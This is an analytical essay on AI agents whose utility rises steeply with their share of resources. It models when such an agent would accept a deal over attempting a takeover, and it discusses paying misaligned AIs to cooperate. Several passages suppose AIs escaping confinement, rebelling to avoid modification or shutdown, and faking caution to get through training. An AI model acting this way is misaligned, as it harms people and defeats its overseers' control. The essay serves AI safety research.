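# AI agents whose utility rises steeply with their share of resources

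## What it means to value a share of resources

To pursue its goals, an AI system needs resources such as money, energy, computing power and, in discussions of the far future, the matter in whole galaxies. Most writing on the subject is about how much of these resources such a system would try to get. Less of it is about whether the system would care about the amount it has or about its share of everything available. If it cares about its share, a small fraction of an enormous total would be worth little to it, even if that fraction were a huge amount in tons or dollars.

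Suppose an AI system must choose between a guaranteed one percent of all the galaxies anyone will ever reach and a gamble that gives it a ten percent chance of getting all of them and otherwise nothing. Most people would presumably take the one percent, since it is far more than any person could use. An agent that considers one percent of the galaxies one hundredth as good as all of them would take the gamble, because a ten percent chance of getting them all is worth ten times as much to it as the guaranteed one percent.

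### Utility and attitudes to risk

Economists describe such choices with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the option with the highest expected utility. "Preference" here means a pattern in what an agent chooses and doesn't imply a feeling of wanting.

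The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that we should expect AI systems to have utility functions because agents without them waste resources and can be exploited. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will spend its money travelling in circles, and a competitor who notices can take advantage of it. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove such inconsistencies until they behaved like the rational agents of economic theory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more cautious in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that an agent loses little by being somewhat incoherent if it does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit it. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, also acknowledges that exact maximisation is generally too hard to compute, so real systems could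 at best approximate it. An approximation is enough for most of what follows.

If each further unit of resources adds less utility than the one before, the curve of an agent's utility against its resources bends downward and is called concave. If each unit adds the same utility, the curve is a straight line, and if each adds more, it bends upward and is called convex. The curve's shape determines the agent's attitude to risk. For example, an agent might have to choose between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so an agent with linear or convex utility takes it. An agent whose utility is concave enough takes the $40.

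Utility numbers describe which gambles an agent would accept. Suppose an agent gains more utility from going from $10 to $11 than from going from $1,000 to $1,001. Forethought points out that this doesn't imply the agent would work less hard to go from $1,000 to $1,001. Likewise, any claim that a small share is "worth little" to an agent is a claim about what the agent would risk to get more.

### Amounts and shares

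Some notation helps. Let *R* stand for the attainable resources, meaning everything that the parties in a situation could come to control between them, and let *r* stand for the amount that one agent ends up with. The agent's proportional share is

*s* = *r* / *R*,

a number between 0 and 1. An agent has an absolute preference if its utility depends on *r* alone, whatever the total is and whatever others hold: *U* = *f*(*r*). It has a share-based preference if its utility depends on the proportion itself: *U* = *g*(*s*).

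As long as *R* stays the same, an agent's choices cannot show whether it values absolute resources or its share of them. For any absolute function *f*, the share-based function *g*(*s*) = *f*(*sR*) ranks every option in the same order. For example, an AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible and can make *c* of them from each unit of resources has utility *cr*, which equals (*cR*)*s*. Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant changes no decision, so this system takes the same gambles as one that cares only about its share and values it linearly. Forethought calculate that if such a system had an even chance of seizing the universe, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe to keep it from trying. Yet the system's goal is only to make paperclips, and its share matters only because the amount of matter available is fixed.

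Dividing a resource into shares also only works if what one party has, another lacks. This is true of matter and energy but much less so of influence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could change the toppings just by suggesting it. Each friend has full power over the order at the same time, so it would make no sense to ask what share of that power each one holds.

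### Two tests

The first test for telling the two preferences apart changes the total, *R*, while the agent's own amount, *r*, stays the same. An agent with an absolute preference is indifferent to the change, while an agent with a share-based preference is worse off when *R* grows and better off when it shrinks. To reveal the difference, the test must have the agent choose between options that differ in *R*. Changing *R* beforehand and watching how the agent then gambles is not enough, because an agent with linear utility ranks gambles over *r* in the same order at every known *R*, whichever preference it has. If the choice is between one galaxy out of a hundred and two out of a thousand, the absolute agent takes two and the share-based agent takes one, because 1% is more than 0.2%.

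The second test also keeps the agent's amount fixed but changes what other parties hold. If they gain by adding to the attainable total, *s* falls and the share-based agent loses. If they gain by claiming unclaimed resources, *R* and *s* stay the same, so an agent that still objects must be comparing its holdings with theirs. The table follows an agent that holds 20 units throughout and has a single rival.

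| Situation | Attainable total *R* | Rival holds | Agent's share of *R* | Agent's share of all current holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 30 | 20% | 40% |
| Explorers find 100 more units, still unclaimed | 200 | 30 | 10% | 40% |
| Rival claims 30 unclaimed units | 100 | 60 | 20% | 25% |
| Rival loses 20 units that someone can replace | 100 | 10 | 20% | 67% |
| Rival loses 20 units for good | 80 | 10 | 25% | 67% |

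The last two columns differ in every row after the first, and the difference matters most for violence. Destroying a rival's goods always raises an agent's share of what everyone now holds, but it raises the agent's share of what is attainable only if nobody can replace the goods. Bombing a factory doesn't change *R* if its owners can rebuild it from the same steel, whereas wasting energy permanently reduces *R*. So an agent that cares about its share of present holdings always has a reason to destroy rivals' goods, while an agent that cares about *s* has one only in special cases.

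*An Abstract Model of Historical Processes* (2016) describes the first sort of agent mathematically. Each agent's utility combines two terms, which the modeller weights. One is the square root of the agent's size, which rewards growth. The other, dominance, is the square of the agent's share of all power in the system, divided by the sum of every agent's squared share. With two agents of sizes 1 and 2, the smaller has a third of the power but a dominance of only a fifth. If it destroys half of its rival, its dominance rises to a half even though it hasn't grown. Agents become more willing to use violence to shrink others when the modeller puts more weight on dominance, and they cooperate more when growth has more weight.

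Both tests would give less clear results in practice. An agent with a purely absolute preference may still try to stop a rival from taking unclaimed resources, because it had hoped to take them itself or because the rival could use them against it. *r* therefore has to mean the amount the agent finally ends up with.

Logarithmic utility, the usual model of diminishing returns, also makes it harder to tell whether an agent values its share or its absolute amount of resources. The essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* imagines two parties who divide a fixed total and then learn that it will grow, first by half and then a thousandfold. Growth allows divisions in which both gain, and the essay argues that after a thousandfold expansion neither would care very much whether it got 50 or 90 percent. Two agents who care only about their shares cannot both gain this way, because their shares add up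 to one before and after the expansion. But the essay itself uses logarithmic utility, and an agent with resources *r*, equal to a share *s* of a total *R*, has utility log *r* = log *s* + log *R*, so going from 50 to 90 percent adds the same utility at any total. The essay acknowledges this in a footnote and appeals instead to psychology, arguing that most people would be far keener to double an income of $100,000 than to double a windfall of $100 million. An agent with logarithmic utility could therefore bargain hard over percentages while caring only about amounts, and it would show its absolute preference only by welcoming growth.

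### Always wanting more is not the same as steepness

Let *g*(*s*) be an agent's utility from a share *s* of the resources, scaled so that having nothing is worth 0 and having everything is worth 1. Utility is steep here if a small share gives only a small part of the value of the whole. In the mildest case, utility is linear, and 1 percent of the resources gives 1 percent of the value. If utility is the square of the share, 1 percent of the resources gives 0.01 percent of the value. By contrast, if utility is the square root of the share, 1 percent gives 10 percent. The agent would be indifferent between keeping *s* and staking it on a gamble that wins everything with probability *g*(*s*) and otherwise leaves it with nothing.

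*All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an extreme case, an agent whose utility doubles with every unit of resources it gains. In the essay, this agent owns the whole Earth except for one townhouse, whose occupant can destroy the accessible universe if attacked. The agent attacks despite having one chance in eighty billion of success, because it values the small gain more than everything it already has. One commenter replied that such agents would nearly always gamble themselves into ruin. Another pointed out that the gambling ends if the agent ever secures all resources. An agent that values its share of resources always has such an end point, because a share cannot exceed one.

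An agent can also prefer more to less at every level and not be steep at all. Forethought recommend training AI systems toward the function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*αw*),

where *w* is the agent's wealth in dollars and *α* sets how sharply the curve bends. It rises for ever. With *α* at 0.01, though, $1,000 already yields 99.995 percent of all the utility the agent could ever get. If the attainable total were a trillion dollars, that would be a billionth of it. Such an agent would always accept another dollar and would risk almost nothing for the remaining trillion.

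The same function shows why steepness is hard to measure with small stakes. If *α* is ten thousand times smaller, the agent is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so its utility looks linear in any test with prizes of that size. Over most of the trillion dollars, its utility is still nearly flat, because about $4 million, a few millionths of the total, gives it 98 percent of the value. Steepness depends on the total as well as on the agent, so an experiment with small stakes can fail to reveal it, or can show steepness that would vanish at a larger scale.

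### Why almost any goal makes resources useful

An AI system can have an interest in resources that nobody built into it. It may pursue them as an instrumental goal, because they help it achieve something else, rather than as a final goal, which it would pursue for its own sake. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) includes resource acquisition among several "drives" that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have, meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money for chess books and tutors. Its harmless goal therefore gives it reasons to break into computers and rob banks, and nothing in the goal counts against doing so.

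*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the argument mathematically. It divides a universe into regions, lets the agent's resources determine which actions it can take in each, and defines the agent's utility as a sum over the regions' final states. Extra resources can only add to the available actions, so they never hurt, and they help whenever the best plan needs them. The agent will therefore take an action that increases its resources unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. This is true even in regions whose condition doesn't affect its utility, and the paper's intended example is the region where people live.

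Not every goal gives an AI reason to acquire more resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Bostrom adds that the benefit of acquiring resources has to outweigh the effort, which it may not for an agent with poor technology or with rivals who claimed the resources first.

But the argument is only about whether more resources help, not how much. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources indefinitely to recheck the count if it had nothing better to do, although each check would be worth far less than the last. An observer who saw only the endless acquisition might think the agent's utility rises steeply with resources, when it is nearly flat.

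The shape of an agent's utility curve depends on what it can do with resources and how it values the results. If one more unit always makes one more paperclip and the agent values paperclips linearly, its utility is linear in resources. If it carries out its best projects first and then has to turn to poorer ones, its utility is concave in resources, which *All About Concave and Convex Agents* takes to be the usual case in nature. Neither factor makes utility depend on the agent's share of the total. That requires the agent to want a large share for its own sake or to be in a situation where a large share is a means to something else it wants.

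An AI system could in principle have a utility function that is both steep and share-based, if Bostrom is right that more or less any final goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence, though that leaves open how likely it is. How does such a preference compare with the human motives it resembles, the wish for a fair division and the wish to have more than others? And where would it come from if an AI system did not pick it up by imitating people?

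## How steep utility changes bargaining and conflict

An AI system that could either live alongside people or try to overpower them would have to weigh how likely it is to win and how much better winning would be than what it can get peacefully. The steepness of its utility affects the second. A system that values a small share of resources nearly as much as all of them would be foolish to risk that share in a fight, while one that places almost no value on a small share loses little if it fights and fails.

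### Cooperation against attack

Carl Shulman argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) that whether an AI's pursuit of resources leads to conflict depends on how powerful the AI is. He was responding to Omohundro's argument that almost any advanced AI would seek resources, which makes conflict look hard to avoid. A very powerful AI that doesn't care about people could simply take what it wants. An AI that might win a conflict but can't count on it is less likely to succeed, so it has less motive to try.

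Suppose the AI would win with probability *p*. It does better by cooperating if

*U*(cooperate) > *p* · *U*(win) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(lose),

which is the same as saying that *p* must be smaller than

[*U*(cooperate) − *U*(lose)] / [*U*(win) − *U*(lose)].

This fraction is how far cooperation takes the AI from its worst outcome towards its best. If cooperation takes it 90 percent of the way, it attacks only when its chance of winning is above 90 percent. Shulman suggested two ways to reduce the danger if nobody can build reliably safe AIs, and both raise the fraction. Developers could build systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and they could make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

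In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon gave the example of a young AI that is still confined. It thinks it has an 80 percent chance of escaping and taking over the universe, and a 20 percent chance that its developers will catch it and shut it down. If it stays put, it gets a reward, which her slide showed as a lollipop. The AI stays if it values the lollipop more than 80 percent as much as the universe. Salamon argued that people have preferences of this kind, even though it sounds absurd. She cited a question, which she attributed to Posner, about choosing between a happy life for certain and a 10 percent chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol years. Most people apparently choose the happy life. Salamon said she wouldn't, but she expected that anyone would refuse the gamble if the chance were small enough, for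 instance one in 10^20.

### The acceptance share

The smallest guaranteed share that an agent prefers to a gamble on taking everything is its acceptance share. To calculate it, let the agent's utility be

*u*(*s*) = *s*^*k*,

which is 0 for nothing and 1 for everything. The curve is concave if *k* is below 1, a straight line if *k* is 1, and convex if *k* is above 1. Suppose that an attempted takeover wins everything with probability *p* and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing. The attempt then has an expected utility of *p*. A guaranteed share is just as good when *s*^*k* = *p*, so the acceptance share is

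*s*\* = *p*^(1/*k*).

The last row of the table uses logarithmic utility for comparison, in the form *u* = ln(1 + *r*/*r*₀). Here *r*₀ is roughly the amount at which diminishing returns set in, and the attainable total *R* is 10^20 times as large. An agent with this utility function gets half the utility of having all of *R* from about 10^10 times *r*₀, a ten-billionth of the total.

| Utility | 10% chance of takeover | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
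|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | 1% | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| *k* = 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| *k* = 2 | 32% | 71% | 95% | 99.5% |
| *k* = 10 | 79% | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Logarithmic, *R* = 10^20 *r*₀ | about 10^−18 | about 10^−10 | 1% | 63% |

The rows differ most when the agent is weak. With a 10 percent chance of takeover, the logarithmic agent would settle for practically nothing, while the agent with *k* = 10 wants 79 percent. Even with a 1 percent chance, it would want 63 percent. Shulman observes that an AI has less motive to fight when it is less likely to win. This is still true of the agent with *k* = 10, but its weakness barely lowers the share it would settle for. The shape of the curve hardly matters when an agent is almost certain to win, because even an agent with logarithmic utility then wants most of the total.

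All of this assumes the agent is certain that people will keep their promise. If it thinks they will do so with probability *q*, it compares *q* · *s*^*k* with *p*, and the acceptance share rises to (*p*/*q*)^(1/*k*). With *k* = 2 and an even chance of takeover, people would have to promise the agent 75 percent of all resources if *q* is 0.9, and 91 percent if *q* is 0.6. If *q* is smaller than *p*, no offer is large enough, whatever the shape of the curve. Both probabilities are the agent's own estimates, so people may not know how much they would have to offer.

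Holding out for a large share is not by itself evidence of steep utility. People also reject small shares when they think an offer is unfair, and they may want a fair division rather than the whole total.

### Are most goals cheap to satisfy?

In the conference abstract *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman argued that, apart from a narrow class of exceptions, very different goals would make AIs risk-averse about resources, much as they make AIs want resources. Most AIs would then prefer a credible offer of cooperation to a conflict they were not very likely to win, and developers could choose goals that made them even more cautious.

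Salamon's talk considers an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the maximum, the AI prefers that trillionth for certain to a 10 percent chance of everything. If reaching the maximum would take the whole universe, the AI prefers the gamble. Salamon's more surprising case is a maximum far beyond what the universe could hold, say 10^200 copies. If there is a one in 10^20 chance that unknown physics would give access to vastly more resources, the possible gain outweighs anything the AI could do with ordinary matter, so it would use what it has for physics experiments. Doubling its matter wouldn't double the chance of a breakthrough, so the AI may be fairly risk-averse about ordinary resources.

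On this account, the AIs that would gamble are those whose goals happen to be about as large as the universe. That looks like a narrow class, but the argument about physics is speculative, and Salamon claimed only that it may well make such an AI risk-averse.

It also works only for absolute preferences. An agent that values its share can never get more utility than it would from holding everything, however much new matter is found. A one in 10^20 chance of a breakthrough is therefore worth at most 10^−20 of that maximum, and the agent would go on bargaining over ordinary resources as before. Similarly, a trillionth of the universe may be enough matter to fulfill a goal with a small maximum, but it wouldn't satisfy an agent that wants a large share. An AI with a steep share-based preference would be one of the exceptions that Shulman allowed for.

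### Growth and the motive to grab

If shares matter less as the total grows, economic growth could make conflict less likely. This is the hope behind *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, although logarithmic utility alone doesn't make the difference between 50 and 90 percent matter less after a thousandfold expansion. The essay also argues that a party that tries to take more risks opposition and conflict, and could lose what it would otherwise have had. This argument gets stronger as the total grows, even with logarithmic utility.

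Suppose an agent with the utility ln(1 + *r*/*r*₀) can either take half of the total for certain or fight for 90 percent of it and get nothing if it loses. If the total is 100 times *r*₀, fighting is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 87 percent. If the total grows a thousandfold, the chance has to be above 95 percent, because winning adds about the same utility as before but losing forfeits much more.

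Growth has no such effect on an agent that cares about its share. If its utility is the square of its share, it will fight for the 90 percent whenever its chance of success is above 31 percent, both before and after the expansion. An agent with linear utility will fight whenever its chance is above 56 percent, and growth doesn't change that either. Growth makes an agent more peaceful only if its returns to resources diminish quickly enough.

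*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges that the value people place on relative status can limit how far growth aligns their goals. It argues that a vast expansion would still help somewhat, because large differences in wealth would then be compatible with a high standard of living for everyone. This would reassure someone who wants both status and comfort, but not an agent that wants only a larger share. The essay calls the desire for power over others a remaining problem and connects it to security, because if a richer neighbour can overpower you, you need to care about your share whatever your final goals are. It answers that a party can defend itself even against others with far more resources, but leaves the argument for this to be made elsewhere.

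The essay's argument also depends on the parties in effect making a single decision about the whole expansion. Someone on $100,000 a year might happily agree to any division that brings them $100 million. But if the growth arrives in many steps, the parties negotiate each step from a new starting point, and the last doubling may seem as worth fighting over as the first.

### Training AIs to avoid risk

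Developers could try to train AIs to be cautious rather than rely on them to be so. Forethought recommends combining this training with payments for cooperating. An AI with a goal its developers didn't intend has little reason not to rebel if they would otherwise modify it or shut it down. A wage that it can spend on its own goals gives it a reason to cooperate, because it could lose that wage by rebelling.

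In the main example, the AI has the utility function described earlier, 1 − *e*^(−*αw*), with *α* at 0.01. It has an even chance of taking over the universe, and gets nothing if it fails. It believes there is only a 51 percent chance that people will pay what they promise, but it cooperates if people promise it about $394. Its utility can never go above 1, and $394 already brings it to 0.98. A 51 percent chance of 0.98 is worth just over 0.5, which is the value of an even chance of the universe. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the payment comes to about 10 cents a day.

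The general formula for the payment is

(1/*α*) · ln[*q* / (*q* − *p*)].

If the AI thinks people are 90 percent likely to keep their promise, the payment falls to $81. If its chance of takeover also falls to 10 percent, $12 is enough. In the original example, an AI with a utility of *s*² would want 99 percent of the universe, because it discounts any promise for the risk that people will break it, and only a very large promise would still be worth more to it than attempting a takeover.

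AIs with steep utility could demand a large share of resources even for small favours. Suppose developers want a misaligned AI to settle a mathematical conjecture that is useful for safety, and that doing so would lower its chance of a successful takeover from 50 to 49 percent. Forethought calculate that an AI with linear utility would want almost 2 percent of the universe for this, while their risk-averse AI would want $1.99. The same calculation gives 14 percent of the universe for a utility of *s*² and 67 percent for *s*^10. These steeper AIs value a small share so little that it can't make up for losing even one percentage point of their chance of takeover.

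Steepness also affects whose offers an AI would accept. A risk-averse AI cares more about how credible an offer is than about its size, so Forethought expect that such an AI would be hard for outsiders to bribe. Their example AI would take a 51 percent chance of $394 over a 50 percent chance of the universe. By contrast, an AI with a utility of *s*² would turn down a guaranteed tenth of all resources for a stranger's promise of half, even if it thought the stranger had only a 5 percent chance of delivering.

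The proposal stops working when takeover looks nearly certain, because people would then have to convince the AI that they were even more certain to pay. Forethought accept that this may be impossible with extremely powerful systems. Salamon described the same limit. She said people needn't worry about an AI much weaker than they are and can trade with one of middling strength, but have nothing to offer one that is more likely to escape than they are to keep their word. Forethought suggest making deals earlier, with a less powerful AI or with the same AI earlier in its training. Such an AI has to consider that an apparent chance to take over could be a test or that monitors could be watching it. It might accept payment to reveal its real goals or to do safety research, which could help people align later, more powerful systems.

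Another objection comes from a commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, who suspects that a cautious AI might kill everyone as a precaution because living people could do something unexpected. Forethought replies that its risk-averse AI would care almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. Payment would let the AI achieve a little of what it wants even if things go badly afterwards, and it prefers this to a takeover that is less likely to succeed but would remove the danger altogether. Too much risk aversion, however, could lead an AI to steal. Given a choice between cooperating for a 51 percent chance of $394 and stealing $10 with a 99 percent chance of success, the example AI would cooperate, but one about eight times as risk-averse would steal.

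Training may not make an AI cautious about gambling for resources. Forethought suggests offering AIs real choices, such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, rewarding the cautious choice and letting the AI spend what it wins. Developers cannot safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world during training, so they would have to hope that caution about small sums carries over to the largest stakes. An AI that already wanted vast resources and understood its situation could choose the $4 every time to get through training. Forethought says developers would be in trouble if this happened. It thinks the training makes such an AI less likely, partly because the training can succeed without giving the AI the right goal. On this view, an AI that wants paperclips is safe enough to bargain with if it prefers a smaller certain gain to a gamble on a larger one.

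They also expect risk aversion to survive reflection, because an AI with their utility function has consistent preferences that nobody can exploit, and so has no obvious reason to change them. The same argument applies to an agent with steep utility, since maximising the expected value of *s*² is also consistent. A more intelligent AI would therefore not necessarily abandon steep utility.

### Two steep rivals

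The examples so far have had only one steep agent. Now suppose two AIs are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning a war for everything, and each values a share *s* of the resources at *s*². Half of the resources is worth 0.25 to each, while war has an expected value of 0.5. Each would need 71 percent to keep the peace, so no division satisfies both. With ten equal rivals, each has a one in ten chance of winning and would need 32 percent, which adds up to more than three times the available resources.

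The same problem could arise between copies of one AI. Forethought notes that a model's copies may not care about resources that go to the other copies, so it recommends paying each copy separately to be safe. Paying each copy 10 cents a day is affordable, but if each wanted a large share of everything for itself, it would be impossible to satisfy them all.

War usually destroys things, which ought to make peace more attractive. Whether it does depends on how the rivals measure their shares. Suppose that war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources and that the rivals compare what they hold with the original total. The winner's utility is then (1 − *d*)², and the war is worth half of that to each side before it starts. An even split is at least as good if

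½(1 − *d*)² ≤ ¼,

which is true when *d* is at least 29 percent. No division beats fighting if the war would destroy less. Steeper rivals tolerate more destruction. With *k* = 10 the figure is 46 percent, and it approaches but never reaches 50 percent as *k* grows. Agents with an absolute preference and a utility of *r*² would reason in exactly the same way.

If the rivals value their share of whatever remains, the winner gets 100 percent of it, whether the war destroys a tenth of the resources or nine tenths. Fighting is worth 0.5 to each side in either case, so the loss of resources deters neither. They would still have a reason to avoid a war that might wipe out both sides. If the chance of that were above 50 percent, both would prefer to split the resources.

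### A lottery in place of war

The two rivals would both do better to toss a coin for everything. Each gets the same even chance as in a war, but without the destruction. If they value their share of the original total, the coin toss is worth 0.5 to each, which is more than either a destructive war or an even split. A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggests this as the natural form of trade between strongly convex agents, with the coin weighted to reflect their relative power.

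The loser of the toss has to hand over everything it owns in return for nothing, but if it still has its forces, it could fight instead and have an even chance of winning. Since each side can foresee this, neither has much reason to trust the arrangement. Another commenter points out that the loser would hand everything over under timeless decision theory, on which an agent acts as it would have wanted others to predict. But this helps only if the other side can reliably predict what the loser will do.

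Breaking the lottery into smaller bets would make it easier to honour. Suppose that utility is the square of resources, that a rival's chance of winning a war always equals its current share, and that war would destroy a tenth of everything. If the rivals keep making fair bets until one has practically all the resources, a rival with share *s* has a probability *s* of being that one. Continuing is therefore worth *s* to it, while war is worth only 0.9² × *s*, or 0.81*s*. A rival that has just lost a bet does better to hand over the stake than to fight, as long as the stake is under 19 percent of what it held before the bet. This depends entirely on war being destructive in a way the rivals care about. If they value only their share of whatever remains, destruction doesn't make war worse for them, so the loser of even the smallest bet would prefer to fight.

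People could also offer a steep AI a lottery. An agent with *k* = 10 and a 10 percent chance of takeover wants a guaranteed 79 percent of everything, but it would also accept a slightly better than 10 percent chance of getting everything. It is not obvious that people should prefer the lottery, because they might lose, as Salamon said of tossing a coin for the universe. Someone with the logarithmic utility in the table would rather give up the 79 percent, because the remaining 21 percent is worth nearly as much to them as everything.

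Offering the AI a lottery looks more promising when the AI is very weak and its utility very steep. In the story of the last townhouse on Earth, the AI attacks even though its chance of success is one in eighty billion. A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* proposes that the occupant offer it slightly better odds of getting the townhouse, on condition that it shuts down and returns the world if it loses. The AI should accept, and the occupant would almost certainly get the world back. The deal again works only if the AI keeps its word after losing.

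### Trading on an uncertain total

A convex agent can also trade without a lottery when both parties are unsure how rich they will be. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* gives an example in which two friends will, with equal probability, each receive 10 gold coins or each receive 40. One friend's utility is the square root of his gold, and the other's is the square of it. They agree that the convex friend will hand over 5 coins if they turn out poor and receive 5 if they turn out rich. The concave friend's expected utility rises from 4.74 to 4.89, and the convex friend's from 850 to 1,025. One commenter suggests the same kind of trade over the universe, with the convex agent taking more of it if it turns out to be large and giving up its share if it turns out to be small.

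A share-based agent would want the opposite trade. If the convex friend valued the square of his *share* of the gold, he would reject the original deal, because he would give up a quarter of the total if they turn out poor and gain only a sixteenth of it if they turn out rich. He would instead agree to receive 5 coins if they turn out poor and hand over 15 if they turn out rich. This would raise his expected utility from 0.25 to 0.33 and the concave friend's from 4.74 to 4.83.

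An AI that cares about its share of resources rather than the amount might let people have most of a very large universe in exchange for most of a small one, provided that the two sides make the deal before they know the universe's size. Whether people would want this deal depends on how quickly their own returns from extra resources diminish, because they would get the smallest share when there are the fewest resources to divide.

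### Would such agents gamble themselves away?

The most optimistic reply in the debate about convex agents is that they nearly always gamble until they are ruined, so nobody will have to bargain with a powerful one. A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* adds that a more intelligent agent would be ruined sooner. The essay's author partly agrees, reasoning that a convex AI would be in a hurry from the start because the expansion of the universe carries stars out of reach every day, and that it might alarm its operators by trying something reckless.

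Other commenters doubt that this is a safe assumption. The gambling stops once an agent has everything, and a convex agent may find few chances to gain a lot by risking its existence, especially if it already has no rivals and runs as many copies. If it believes resources are limited, it may also aim for the highest chance of getting all of them, which could require it to be patient.

An agent that values its share of resources has no reason to keep gambling once it holds everything. Suppose a hundred such agents each hold 1 percent of the resources and bet against one another until one has everything. Ninety-nine are ruined, as in the optimistic reply. But the winner controls all the resources, so anyone in that world still has to deal with a convex agent. Fair bets make powerful convex agents rare without reducing the resources that convex agents hold on average.

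The reply also leaves out the bets' effects on other people. An attempted takeover, for example, could do them a great deal of harm even if it failed.

### One insatiable preference among many

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the hope that an AI could have enough and then leave people alone. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for their book on superintelligence, they compare the desire for oxygen with the desire to improve the world. People don't stockpile air once they have enough, but they would probably keep improving the world if they could do so easily. A person with both desires is insatiable overall. Likewise, an AI with many complicated goals would have a use for all the resources in the universe if even one of those goals could never be fully satisfied. Even an AI that only wanted one car painted red might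 never have enough, because it could keep checking the colour, like Bostrom's AI recounting its 32 paperclips, and build endless defences around the car.

This is a good argument that the AI would always want more, but we can't infer from it how much the AI would risk to get more. Suppose that 99 percent of an AI's possible utility comes from goals that a tiny amount of resources fully satisfies, and that the last 1 percent rises in proportion to its share of the universe. This AI is insatiable in the sense that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. But if people guarantee it the tiny amount, it has 99 percent of its possible utility, and it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 99 percent.

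Beyond that point, the AI's acceptance share rises quickly, to half of the universe at a 99.5 percent chance of success and nine tenths at 99.9 percent. If takeover is completely safe, the AI takes everything, because even its least important goal is then a sufficient reason. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about this situation, in which a superintelligence can have the Earth and everything else as well, and would have to give up only a little to leave people alone. Their argument leaves open how much of an AI's utility comes from the insatiable goals, which is the important question for an AI that could still lose.

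They add that even an AI that could get enough resources to satisfy it might be dangerous. It might need a whole galaxy, or it might see people as a threat because they could build a rival superintelligence. It might also destroy the Earth just by starting to collect resources here. None of these dangers requires a steep utility function. An AI that already has all the resources it wants could still attack because a rival might take them.

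How people deliver the payment also matters. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* recommends satisfying AIs' easily satisfied preferences, in the hope that they will then concentrate on helping. The main risk it describes is that an AI with such preferences may also want to disempower its developers, and could devote itself entirely to that once its other wants are satisfied.

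In the example with 99 and 1 percent, an AI that keeps its payment even after a failed takeover can't lose the 99 percent, so only the insatiable 1 percent affects its decision. It would then attack whenever its chance of success exceeded the share of the universe it already has, which is close to zero. To deter it, people must be able to withhold what satisfies it, for example by paying a regular wage that stops if it rebels.

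## What experiments and surveys show about human fairness and status

People often turn down a small share of something valuable even when refusing leaves them with nothing. They may want a fair division, or they may hate getting less than someone else, and neither motive is the same as wanting everything. Economists have tried for more than forty years to tell such motives apart, mostly with simple games that people play for real money.

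### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter provides a sum of money, and one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide it with another, the responder. The responder can accept the division or reject it, in which case neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this should make the smallest one possible.

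Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, reported the first ultimatum bargaining experiment, in which participants in Germany divided sums of 4 to 10 marks. Proposers asked to keep about 65 percent on average. Of the 79 offers, 61 percent gave the responder between 40 and 50 percent of the money, and only 8 percent gave less than 20 percent. The paper concluded that people "do not hesitate to punish if their opponent asks for 'too much'".

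Later experiments gave similar results. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, by Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen (2004), is a meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 percent of the pie on average, and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. The rejection rate is this low only because very unequal offers are rare. In *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, Güth and Kocher (2013) report that responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 percent, but acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20 percent.

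An AI with steep utility would accept offers that these responders reject. If it values a share *s* at *s*², a tenth of the pie is worth 0.01 to it and rejection is worth 0, so it would accept a tenth, or even a thousandth. It would hold out for more only if refusing left it some chance of winning everything, and a responder has no such chance. So steep utility can't explain why people turn down 20 percent. They must care about something besides their own share of the original pie, such as what the proposer gets or how the proposer has treated them.

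People sometimes give up money to avoid a very unequal split, even when they get to make the next offer. *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* (van Damme, Binmore and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment by Ochs and Roth in which players took turns making offers and each delay shrank the amount to be divided. Players who rejected a very unequal offer commonly then proposed a division that gave them less than they had just turned down.

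### Disliking being behind

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, explain such behaviour by assuming that many people dislike inequality, especially when they are the ones with less. If a player receives *x* and the other player receives *y*, the first player's utility is

*U* = *x* − *α* · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* · max(*x* − *y*, 0).

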